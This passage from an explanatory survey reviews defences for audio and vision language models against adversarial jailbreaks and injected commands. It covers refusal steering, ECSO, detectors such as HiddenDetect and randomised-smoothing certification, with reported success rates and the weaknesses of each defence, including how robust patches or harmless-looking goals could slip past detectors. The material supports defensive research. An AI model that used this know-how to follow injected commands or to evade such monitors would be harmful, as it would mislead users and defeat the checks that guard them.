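The result depended heavily on how the direction was computed. When Lin and colleagues computed it from the difference between safe and harmful speech, instead of by adding a typed refusal, the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio rose to 84.0%. The direction obtained with the typed refusal could control responses to speech, which suggests that spoken requests still depend on a refusal mechanism that text can activate. The requests were ordinary speech, though, so the result does not show that a wordless perturbation depends on the same mechanism.

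Lin and colleagues also tested altered waveforms. Without the defence, harmful requests succeeded in 51.6% of trials with clean speech, 27.2% with random noise and 24.4% with a gradient-based perturbation. The perturbation therefore made the requests less effective, probably by making them harder to understand. The defence reduced the success rate to 7.2% with noise and 6.0% with the perturbation, but this is weak evidence that it can stop a perturbation made to control the model.

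Similar steering can reduce image jailbreaks. *Localize and Neutralize* reports that a steering method called ASTRA cut their success rate from 82.7% to 15.5% at a perturbation budget of 32/255, while masking visual tokens instead cut it to 0.9%.

Encouraging refusal only helps when the model should refuse. When an image makes a model recommend GameStop or copy a user's question into an email, the user's request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. ECSO, a defence that checks the model's output, was also developed for harmful requests. With ECSO in place, images with a perturbation budget of 32/255 still made Qwen2-VL copy the user's request into the attacker's command in 99.1% of trials.

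### Detecting an attack from internal vectors

A system could also look for signs of an attack and reject the input. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that makes several versions of a picture, for example by flipping it or changing its colours, and checks whether the image encoder gives them similar vectors. Such changes should leave the meaning of an ordinary photograph much the same but may stop a delicate perturbation from working.

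The average cosine similarity between a picture and its altered versions was lower for adversarial pictures than for ordinary photographs in all three models: 0.605 versus 0.860 in MiniGPT-4, 0.310 versus 0.496 in InstructBLIP, and 0.396 versus 0.452 in LLaVA. The ranges overlapped in LLaVA, so a threshold that caught most attacks there would probably also reject many harmless pictures. No single threshold would work for all three models, because ordinary photographs in LLaVA scored lower on average than adversarial ones in MiniGPT-4.

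This detector identifies adversarial images by their fragility, so it could miss images that work through robust features. Moving patches and the feature-matching images that fool closed models would be hard tests, because their makers often design them to survive cropping and colour changes.

Lin and colleagues describe another detector, HiddenDetect, which monitors a vision-language model's internal activations for patterns associated with harmful requests. It could catch an attack even if the picture looks innocent and the encoder's output seems normal. But like the defences that encourage refusal, it may miss an attack whose goal is not recognisably harmful, such as a biased product recommendation.

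### What certified robustness guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation of a particular input, within a stated budget, can change the system's answer. The proof covers even perturbations that nobody has thought of, whereas most defences are judged by whether they stop the attacks researchers have tried. It does not guarantee that the original answer is correct.

Randomised smoothing, one of the methods that Bailey and colleagues cite, works by voting. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose that answer has a probability p of more than one half. No perturbation can then change the vote if its length is below

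R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies still produce the same answer.

The budgets remain small because a larger one requires more noise. Take a scale on which black is 0 and white is 1. With σ = 0.25, which already makes a picture very grainy, and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing all 150,528 colour values by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length

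(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1

This is more than ten times the certified limit, although people would barely notice the change. A perturbation of length 0.58, spread evenly over the picture, would change each value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. To certify a length of 6.1 with the same p, σ would have to be about 2.6, more than twice the full range from black to white, and noise that strong would leave almost nothing of the picture for the model to describe.

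Smoothing is harder to apply to language models than to classifiers because it relies on counting votes across noisy copies of the input. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, while a language model may word the same reply differently for each copy. Smoothing therefore suits a narrow question, such as whether a picture contains a weapon, better than a whole conversation. It also requires running the model many times for each answer, and a certificate for small changes does not cover a visible patch whose pixels can take any value.
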